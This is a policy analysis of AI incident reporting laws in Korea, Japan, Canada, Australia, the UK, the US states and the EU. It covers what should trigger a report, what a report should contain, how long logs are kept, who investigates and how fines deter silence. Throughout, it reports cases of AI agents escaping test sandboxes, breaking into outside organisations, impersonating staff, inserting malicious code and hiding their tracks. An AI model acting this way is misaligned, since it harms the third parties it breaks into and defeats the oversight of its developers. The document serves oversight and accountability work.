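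Signing promises and passing laws are only weakly related in this group. South Korea is on neither list, yet it has the most relevant statute. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. The act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users.

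Korea's rule sets no reporting deadline that starts when an incident occurs, so a developer can describe its response system to the ministry without promptly reporting each incident. The highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. But Korea already has a legal basis for reporting and has settled who must report and to whom. It could create an incident reporting duty by adding a trigger and a deadline, which is much less work than starting from nothing.

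Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the act has no fines. Officials could use it to ask a developer about an incident that was already public, but they would have more trouble using it to discover one that nobody had disclosed. A cyber defence law passed the same month requires operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems, so, like most cyber laws, it does not cover AI developers.

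Canada drafted a reporting requirement years before the incidents of 2026. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022, would have required anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to notify a minister as soon as feasible if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm. The words "likely to" would have covered some near misses. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Signatories to the government's voluntary 2023 code agreed to keep a database of reported incidents but did not commit to sending it to anyone. Nichols (2026) wrote in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the Paris Call's commitments.

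Australia has the strongest reason to act. Prime Minister Albanese's name was on the Call for Control when Finland published it on September 21, two days before he told the United Nations about the Medicare breach. Australia's existing laws require victims to report attacks quickly. An operator of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it seriously disrupts an essential service and within 72 hours otherwise, and many businesses must report a ransom payment within 72 hours. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the government in August that its agent had been inside the portal. In December 2025, half a year before the intrusion, the government had decided to rely on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act.

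The United Kingdom has moved furthest since the summer. On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the duties of companies that run essential services. He said in a speech that the changes would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). His written statement to Parliament the same day committed the government only to "consider how" the bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government would also set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

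The government tabled its amendment a week later, on October 19. Telecompaper says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, says it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. A reporting duty has to cover foreign developers, because a law limited to British ones would have missed every 2026 incident described so far.

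The amendment leaves ministers to decide what developers must report and when. They would do this through secondary legislation, which are detailed rules made under an act, after consulting industry. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the rules define an incident. The Paris signatories left these questions open, and so far the UK has too. Baker added that reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents as they ran.

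On November 18, a month after the government tabled the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. The AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' consent, and the committee warned that this cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. It recommended several approaches, including targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. It also asked for evidence on how the UK could secure that convention while chairing the G20 in 2027.

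Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in early December Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. The government hopes instead for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting before the talks end.

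Reynolds was talking about testing. His argument, like the Trump administration's about competition, is much weaker against a reporting duty, which need not delay a release. The large American developers already have reporting duties in California and the EU, so a British duty would add a recipient and perhaps a shorter deadline to work they should already be doing. The UK could therefore finish its reporting rules before the G20 talks and take a working model to Manchester.

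## What should trigger a report, what should it contain, and what should follow?

California, New York and Illinois require a report mainly when somebody has been hurt, so a California official could conclude that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported. To learn of such events, lawmakers could also require a report when a safeguard fails, or when a model shows a dangerous ability or behaviour that its developer did not expect.

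### Three triggers and four invented cases

The cases below all involve models made by Halden, the invented developer.

- A pharmacy chain uses a Halden agent to fill in repeat prescriptions. The agent confuses two units, 30 customers get the wrong dose and two of them go to hospital. The agent had permission to do the work, nobody had built a check on doses, and Halden already knew that its models make this kind of mistake.
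- An engineer sets up a test network wrongly, which leaves an agent with internet access for a weekend. The agent reads some public web pages.
- In a properly sealed test, a new model writes working attack code for the equipment in electrical substations. Halden's specialists had predicted that no model would manage this for another year.
- An agent under test finds a stranger's password and tries to log in, but a monitoring program cuts the connection. Halden has seen this happen five times before.

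| Case | Harm done | Safeguard failed | Surprising danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | Report | No report | No report |
| Open test network | No report | Report | No report |
| Substation attack code | No report | No report | Report |
| Blocked login | No report | Depends on how the law counts safeguards | Report the first time only |

A law that required reports only of harm would cover the wrong doses, which the authorities might hear about from the hospital anyway. The developer would have to report the open network only if the law covered failed safeguards. The agent did no damage that weekend, but the same mistake could let a more aggressive agent escape.

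The blocked login is harder to classify. Halden's limits on the agent failed, since it tried to enter a stranger's server, but the monitor worked. Developers usually have several layers of protection. Requiring a report for every failed layer would produce a great many reports, but near misses would go unreported if the law applied only when all the layers failed. A workable compromise is to require a report when only one layer was left.

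Only a law that requires companies to report what surprises them would cover the substation code. This may be the report a government would want most, because electricity companies could start checking their equipment before criminals had a similar model. But each company would decide for itself what surprised it. A law could instead require a report whenever a model's abilities exceed those described in the company's last written risk assessment. A company might respond by writing assessments so alarming that no model could exceed them, but if it also had to send those to the government, officials would at least have had a warning.

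Surprise also wears off, so by the sixth blocked login Halden expects this behaviour, even though it is no safer than it was the first time. A law that used all three triggers would cover all four cases.

### What a company can know on the first day

The state laws' provision on deception requires a company to settle questions that often only an investigation can answer. Arnold and Llerena object that the report should come first, because it is supposed to produce the facts. If a company must answer these questions before it has to report, the authority hears nothing about the doubtful cases, where it most needs information. They conclude that either deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that neither should be necessary.

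Every trigger requires a company to know something, so the disagreement is about which facts to use. Halden can see from its network records on Monday that its agent logged in to Brightwater's ordering system, but it may need weeks to find out whether the agent also hid what it was doing.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They suggest reporting unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. As a test for companies, this has much the same fault as the one they criticise, because an engineer cannot know on the first day what would change an official's view of the risk. It works better as a principle for an agency, which could use the narrow rulemaking power they also propose to turn it into a list of observable events.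 The agency could add events as models changed and remove those that no longer provided useful information.

The danger is that the agency takes years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with CIRCIA, the cyber reporting law of 2022, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A legislature could avoid that delay by putting a first list in the statute, to apply until the agency replaced it. The list might include these events:

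- an agent enters an outside computer system without permission, or sends an outside organisation something that nobody told it to send;
- an agent switches off or alters its own logs or monitoring;
- somebody copies a model's weights without permission;
- the developer's staff conclude that a customer has used a model to break into an identifiable organisation;
- somebody dies or goes to hospital, apparently because of what a model did.

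The first item alone would have covered the Hugging Face, Medicare, visa and Philadelphia cases, without OpenAI or Anthropic having to explain why their agents behaved as they did.

### Near misses and unreleased models

A September 2026 GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara recommends extending reporting laws to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, outsiders investigate them or the industry learns from them.

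The best argument for including near misses is that they outnumber accidents. Hoefer writes that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident. With enough reports, officials could also learn which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm, and stop asking about them.

A company with good monitoring will find more near misses than a careless one, so a broad duty to report them puts most of the work on the companies that look hardest. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from members of the public. A similar hybrid would suit near misses. Developers would have to report those in which only one barrier to harm was left, and could report the rest voluntarily, as the US agencies already invite them to.

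The case for covering unreleased models is stronger. Frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which offers a single reporting standard for California, New York and the EU. Developers may also remove safeguards for a test. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI had turned off the filters that block high-risk hacking for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

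Earlier proposals paid less attention to incidents before deployment. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classed frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation as a "security-critical" sector and called for compulsory reporting, but only of incidents that occur after deployment. It would have missed most of the intrusions of 2026, because they happened during tests or training.

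### Tens of thousands of incidents

Wider triggers bring more reports. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to a press report (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*).

The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers actions by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic. It includes both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, and some tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Mills does not explain how the incidents were counted, and her sources expected the total to grow.

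Her sources say the total is so large because even a small rate of misbehaviour adds up over the hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more, that companies carry out. She cites Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape from a sealed test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. But the model could not solve the tasks in those experiments without escaping, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. When Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs that summer for unauthorized access to outside organisations, it initially found three cases, or one in 47,000 runs.

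The total also depends on what counts as one incident. For example, the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, could be counted as one incident or as 700.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose all developers together record 40,000 problematic episodes a year. In 36,000 of them, the safeguards worked as planned or staff had provoked the behaviour on purpose. The other 4,000 come from 400 separate faults, two of which led to a death or serious injury.

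An official needs two hours to read and file a report, 20 more to follow up each fault, and 800 more to investigate each of the two worst faults. A full-time official works 1,600 hours a year.

| Threshold | What companies report | Reports a year | Hours of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Every episode | 40,000 | 89,600 | 56 |
| Middle | Each separate fault, once | 400 | 10,400 | 6.5 |
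| High | Faults that killed or seriously injured somebody | 2 | 1,644 | 1 |

Under the low threshold, officials spend 80,000 hours reading and filing, and then follow up the same 400 faults as under the middle one. Under the high threshold, they never learn about 398 of those faults. If every kind of episode became ten times as common but the number of faults stayed the same, the low threshold would require about 506 officials, while the middle one would still require 6.5.

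Grouping episodes by fault works only if the developer groups them honestly. A developer could report a new and embarrassing fault as another instance of a known one, so officials would need the power to examine a sample of the underlying episodes.

These figures also leave out round-the-clock coverage. Staffing one desk at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or five to six people, which is nearly as many as all the other work requires at the middle threshold. A small agency would do better to share a desk with a national cyber response team.

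### Short notices, full reports and summaries

A law can also require different levels of detail on different timelines. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, then a thorough report once the event is over or officials ask for it. They favour periodic reports for less urgent matters, citing an argument from evaluators such as METR that these save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release.

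They would allow more time for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack. That was reasonable in July 2026 for an attack the victim had already detected. But it would have been wrong for the Medicare portal, whose operator had not noticed the intrusion. Urgency should depend on whether somebody outside the company could still do something useful with the news. Under that test, the tiers might look like this:

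| Event | What the developer sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is in danger, or an outside organisation needs to protect itself | A short notice to the authority and the victim, then a full report | 24 hours if life is in danger, otherwise 72 hours; full report within 30 days |
| A near miss with one barrier left, or an unexpected dangerous ability | A full report | 30 days |
| Other safeguard failures, and repeats of a fault already reported | A summary with counts | Every three months |

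Halden would send a short notice about the wrong doses and a full report on the substation code, and would include the open test network in its quarterly summary. It would have reported the first blocked login in full and added the later ones to its counts. An official who saw the count rise to six could ask why Halden had not fixed the fault.

The summaries need to include the number of test runs and how the developer searched them. Otherwise a company that checked a million runs and found 50 problems would look worse than one that checked a thousand and found two.

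### What a report should contain

The first notice can be very short. It should state what happened and when, which outside systems or people it affected, whether it is still going on, whom the developer has told, and whom officials can call at night.

The full report has to let an outsider judge how worrying the event was. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face left open, some of them posed by Stephen Casper. Most of them would make good headings for a form:

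- how hard it was to get out of the test environment;
- what task the agents had, and whether their instructions or rewards pushed them towards breaking the limits;
- how the model differed from the public version, including any safeguards that staff had turned off;
- when the event began, when the developer detected it and how, and how much effort it took to stop;
- whether anybody at the company had seen similar behaviour before;
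- when the developer told the victims and the police;
- when and how the developer will restart the work;
- what the developer still does not know.

The instructions an agent was given can change how alarming its behaviour is. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which an evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. The same behaviour would be far more alarming from an agent asked to book a hotel room.

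A company will least want to answer the question about earlier behaviour. OpenAI's answer would have revealed the agents' unauthorized messages in May and June, which the public heard about only in late August.

The EU's Code of Practice already covers some of these points, while California asks for almost none of them. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) define standard components for compulsory reports and think the same components should guide voluntary and public reports. If every report had the same fields, an official could search for all the cases in which an agent used an old password. According to Pogorelec, CISA had a similar aim when it revised its general cyber incident form in November 2026, and the changes should help analysts prioritise reports and spot attacks that might be linked.

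### Keeping the logs

A developer cannot answer a report's questions about an incident if it has deleted its records. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. GovAI recommends that the law specify this.

The EU has logging rules, but not for this purpose. They require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and the organisations that use those systems to keep the logs for at least six months. ComplexDiscovery notes that these rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The six-month minimum is also too short. Anthropic found in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have had no record of the break-in.

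A useful rule would cover the agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning, the network traffic, the monitoring alerts and how staff responded to them, and the test environment's set-up. It should also cover the exact model version, so that investigators can query it and repeat the test.

Storage could be expensive, since OpenAI has said its own review covered billions of runs. To limit this, a law could require developers to keep compact network records of every run for two years, and full transcripts for a shorter time unless somebody suspects an incident. Customers' conversations raise privacy problems that test runs do not, so developers should be able to delete them sooner. The technical details are still unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection among the areas for future work.

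### Identifying the agent

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to establish whose agent took an action. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose model had attacked it.

It is safer for the developer to attach identification outside the agent's reach, because an agent might remove a label it carried or lie about it, as Trajectory Labs' agents lied about working for Epoch AI. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway. The gateway could stamp each connection with a code for the test run, and the developer could register the gateway's addresses with an authority. A victim that found an unfamiliar address in its logs could then ask the authority whose it was.

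This would not have solved the Hugging Face case by itself, because those agents had left the environment where a gateway would have been. It would work better for agents that break the rules while using their normal connection, like the one that submitted the visa forms. In other cases, victims need someone to ask, and the three agencies advise developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

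### Who should investigate

A company knows its own systems best, but it also has the most to lose from a frank account of what went wrong. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, but that is a poor way to find the cause of a specific incident, such as an agent breaking out of a test.

An outside investigator's independence depends on the terms of the inquiry, and OpenAI largely set those terms for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A law could instead let the authority appoint the investigators, and let them decide what evidence to examine and publish their findings. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation crashes but cannot fine anybody, while a separate agency enforces the rules. An investigation need not delay the emergency response.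 The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed in 2024 that officials coordinate the response to a major incident first and look into root causes afterwards.

Unlike crash investigators, people investigating an AI incident may be misled by the system they are examining. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. There is some evidence of such behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that, in a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then cover its tracks. Investigators should therefore trust network records over an agent's own explanation, and avoid using a model to analyse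 an incident it took part in.

Matias and Zhang also call for strong standards on conflicts of interest. Few people outside the frontier companies have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for those companies or hope to.

### Repairs and shared lessons

GovAI's final recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they carry out those plans, and that the lessons be shared across the industry. The check matters because a developer may restart its tests too soon, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A repair plan should therefore include a test that the new safeguards must pass before the work restarts, and the developer should send the result to the authority.

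Other developers need to know about a fault quickly, but the state laws will do little to inform them. New York's yearly summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, and will begin only in January 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If a developer reports a fault in January 2027, its competitors may have to wait a year for the summary, which may then count the incident without describing the fault.

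The companies have a faster channel between themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among those that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The details of how they use this agreement are unclear. A control incident caused by a badly configured test network might fall outside all three categories.

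An authority could send a short anonymous alert within days. Anthropic traced its July 2026 disclosures to a misconfigured test environment that another company had supplied. Any other customers of that supplier would have wanted to know, and an alert could have warned them without naming Anthropic. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They also point to an EU AI Act provision that lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

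### Companies that run agents

Someone other than the developer often runs the agent. In the Trajectory Labs case, an evaluation firm ran frontier agents against another organisation's website, and the companies that had trained the models may have known nothing about it. The pharmacy chain would learn about the wrong doses before Halden did, but the US state laws don't require the chain to report them.

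Neely thinks formal rules can wait. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI both published accounts of the event without being legally required to, and Epoch AI proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it and report fully afterwards. Neely compares this with shipping and electrical safety, where insurers paid for inspections decades before governments regulated. In his view, both organisations were honest because each was certain the other would publish. But that works only when the victim notices, and Epoch AI, as an AI research organisation, is more likely to notice than Services Australia was.

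Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover everyone in the chain between a model and its use. They also think thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, because a modest model with access to a bank's payment system can do more damage than a powerful one that only answers questions. They would instead consider how independently an agent works, where it works and which tools it has.

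Their criteria fit the risk better, but could cover an enormous number of organisations. The two researchers write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. A small shop cannot be expected to analyse its agent's behaviour, so its duty should be light. It could tell the developer when an agent does something seriously wrong, and the authority only if someone outside the business was harmed. Businesses that let agents move large sums or operate machinery without approval could have fuller duties. NIST's account of its workshop lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as unfinished work.

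### Open-weight models

Open-weight models need reporting rules as much as hosted ones do. According to Tech Policy Press, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

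Nobody may be monitoring a downloaded model. The person running it may be a criminal, or a hobbyist who has left it running unattended. A cloud company that rents out the computer can see unusual traffic but usually cannot see what the model is doing, and no company has a record of what a model does on a private machine.

A law can still cover some of the people involved. The developer can report what it learned in its own tests and what users later tell it. Companies that sell access to an open-weight model keep logs like any other host and could have the same duties as Halden. Victims and researchers can report what they find, which is a good reason to accept reports from the public.

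Reports about the best closed models may be the most useful substitute for reports about models run on private machines. Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed developer's lab may soon be available to anyone. If Halden reported its substation code promptly, electricity companies would have those months to repair their equipment.

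## How are reporting duties enforced?

A frontier developer that fails to report an incident risks a fine of up to $1 million in California and up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the EU. By early December 2026, no authority had announced such a fine. California was suing OpenAI, and the European Commission was considering cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, but mainly over how the companies had run their tests.

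### Penalties and powers

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty for failing to report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's Attorney General, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since August 2, 2026 |

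California's penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a court could order much less than the $1 million maximum. The court could also treat each unreported incident as a separate violation, so a company that hid 50 incidents might owe up to $50 million. In Illinois, incident reports will go to the Attorney General as well as the state's emergency agency, so the state's lawyers should more easily notice a missing report.

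The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for those below that (see also Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission can impose the fine without suing first, but it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

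The Commission can also fine a developer that ignores a formal request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model for evaluation. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it.

The date the Commission gained the power to impose fines may matter for the 2026 cases. Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI's five days to report the Hugging Face attack ended on July 25, before the Commission could fine anyone. The five days for the Medicare intrusion would have ended on August 17, after the Commission had gained that power.

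### Silence and the incident itself

A fine for failing to report an incident is separate from liability for the incident. In the hypothetical case where Halden's agent deleted 400 of Brightwater's orders, Brightwater could sue for its losses even if Halden had reported the deletion on time. If Halden had not reported it, the authority could fine Halden even if Brightwater had restored every order from a backup.

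Penalties for failing to report require different proof from claims for damages. To impose a penalty, an authority has to show that the event was reportable, that the company knew enough to trigger the reporting deadline, and that it missed the deadline. To win damages, a victim usually has to show that the company was at fault and that the fault caused a loss.

A lawsuit in Canada shows how hard it can be to penalize a company for failing to report when no law requires it to. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In an ordinary negligence case, the province would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to warn somebody and that a warning would probably have prevented the deaths, while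 a regulator enforcing a reporting law would not have to prove either point.

### When does a fine change the decision?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a person deciding whether to break a law weighs the gain against the likely punishment. Applied to reporting, his argument gives a simple rule. A company that looks only at money will report when

*C < p × F*

where *C* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that the authority finds out about an unreported incident, and *F* is the fine.

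Suppose Halden has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year and reporting an incident would cost it $2 million in legal fees, staff time and lost business. Three percent of its revenue is $600 million. The table shows the expected fine, *p × F*, if the authority always imposes the maximum.

| Chance of being found out | Expected fine with a $1 million cap | Expected fine at 3 percent of turnover |
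|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $10,000 | $6 million |
| 10 percent | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100 percent | $1 million | $600 million |

If the fine is capped at $1 million, Halden saves money by staying silent even if it is certain to be caught. It takes in $1 million in revenue about every 26 minutes. If the fine is based on turnover, Halden saves money by reporting when the chance of discovery is above one in 300.

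But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If Halden expected a fine of $30 million, a twentieth of the EU limit, it would report only if the chance of discovery were above about 7 percent.

Liability for the incident makes silence more tempting. Suppose Brightwater would win $40 million from Halden if it learned who had deleted its orders, and a report would certainly lead to that. Reporting now costs $42 million. Silence costs nothing unless the authority finds out, in which case Halden pays both the fine and the damages. The rule becomes

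*C + L < p × (F + L)*

where *L* is the liability. With a fine of $600 million, Halden reports if the chance of discovery is above 6.6 percent. With a fine of $30 million, the chance has to be above 60 percent. With the $1 million cap, Halden still never reports.

Companies also care about their reputations, and their managers may want to obey the law. If a company is caught failing to report, losing customers can cost it far more than the fine. A large developer that reports under the California law is probably doing so for reasons other than the fine.

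### Finding incidents that nobody reported

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of discovery deters a company as much as doubling the fine. Unlike a fine on its own, discovery also gives the authority the information the law was meant to produce.

Developers can know about many more incidents than the public does. OpenAI told California investigators about more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An authority relying on public disclosures would have known about roughly a third of the cases. Some of the cases may not have been legally reportable.

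KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that silence from Google, Meta and other developers did not prove that their models had caused no incidents. Within months, the public had learned of incidents at both Google and Meta.

Victims can report an intrusion to an authority, but in the 2026 cases where the order of events is known, only Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before the developer told it. Victims are more useful to the authority once the developer has warned them. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the complaint that OpenAI has warned dozens more organisations about intrusions by its agents. In some cases, the agents reached personal details of employees, including names, addresses and birth dates. A law could require developers to send the authority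 a copy of every warning they give victims, which would cost almost nothing and let officials check whether a report was missing.

Auditors may find events that the company has missed. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 intrusion only because it was gathering material for METR. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require could catch an old incident, but too late to help the victim.

Officials can also inspect logs, but reading a random sample is likely to miss rare intrusions. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test runs found three intrusions. An inspector who read a random 1 percent of those runs, or about 1,410 transcripts, would have had about a 3 percent chance of seeing any of them. Searching the network records for connections to outside computers would work much better.

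Employees know where to look for evidence, so one who contacts the authority can save it months of searching. At OpenAI, for example, staff had seen agents exchanging messages on a shared server weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers.

Outside groups can check the safety plans that companies publish. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a new model, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outside groups can't check incidents this way if companies don't report them.

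Several detection methods that are weak individually can be much stronger together. Suppose a victim has a 10 percent chance of exposing an incident, an auditor 20 percent, a log inspection 10 percent and an employee 15 percent. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85), or about 45 percent. For Halden, the expected EU fine at the maximum rate would then be $270 million. The expected California fine would be only $450,000, so better detection cannot make up for such a low cap.

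### American investigations and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general acted first, with the joint letter of August 3, 2026 and the subpoenas from Alabama and California. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September. Dempsey notes that when Bonta issued his subpoena on September 30, he referred to "incidents" in the plural and said he was also monitoring the rest of the industry. Reports of a broader Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers appeared at about the same time, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

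California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Its title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other laws, so it might try to rely on SB 53 later. As filed, the case is mainly about the attack and OpenAI's statements, not about a missing incident report.

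The complaint also covers less well-known cases. Stanciuc lists intrusions or misuse at RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

The complaint is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published account of how it discovered its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of the loss only when Hugging Face told the company, but in its August report OpenAI credited its own monitoring tool and staff. Under a law that counts the reporting deadline from discovery, a court would have to decide which account was right.

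The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, then four months after the attack even an attorney general with subpoena power had not obtained what a good incident report would contain.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It promised to keep working "constructively" with Bonta's office. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

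OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because other developers have had similar incidents. That might justify investigating those companies too, but it is not a defense against the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

### Is the EU investigating?

As of December 6, 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January.

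Earlier accounts went further than the Commission's statement. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU in October as "investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. Both probably meant the requests themselves, which would count as an investigation in everyday speech. The Commission's own statement is better evidence of its legal position.

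The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on that basis would test whether the Act covers models still in development, which lawyers dispute. It might not test the reporting duty, because OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The Commission could still argue that the notification came too late or contained too little information.

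### Computer crime law

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute how people would see the attack on Hugging Face if a foreign state had carried it out. He replied that they would probably call it dangerous cyber-espionage and a likely crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and that indictments or sanctions would follow. OpenAI's agents did much the same thing, but the law may not apply to the company.

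The difference is intent, which a prosecutor generally has to prove. That is difficult here because OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking problems in a closed environment, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted them to enter Hugging Face. An agent cannot be a defendant, and courts have no settled way to treat its goals as its developer's intent. The company that ran the test is known, though, so Fischer and Presta go too far in writing that no clear responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself.

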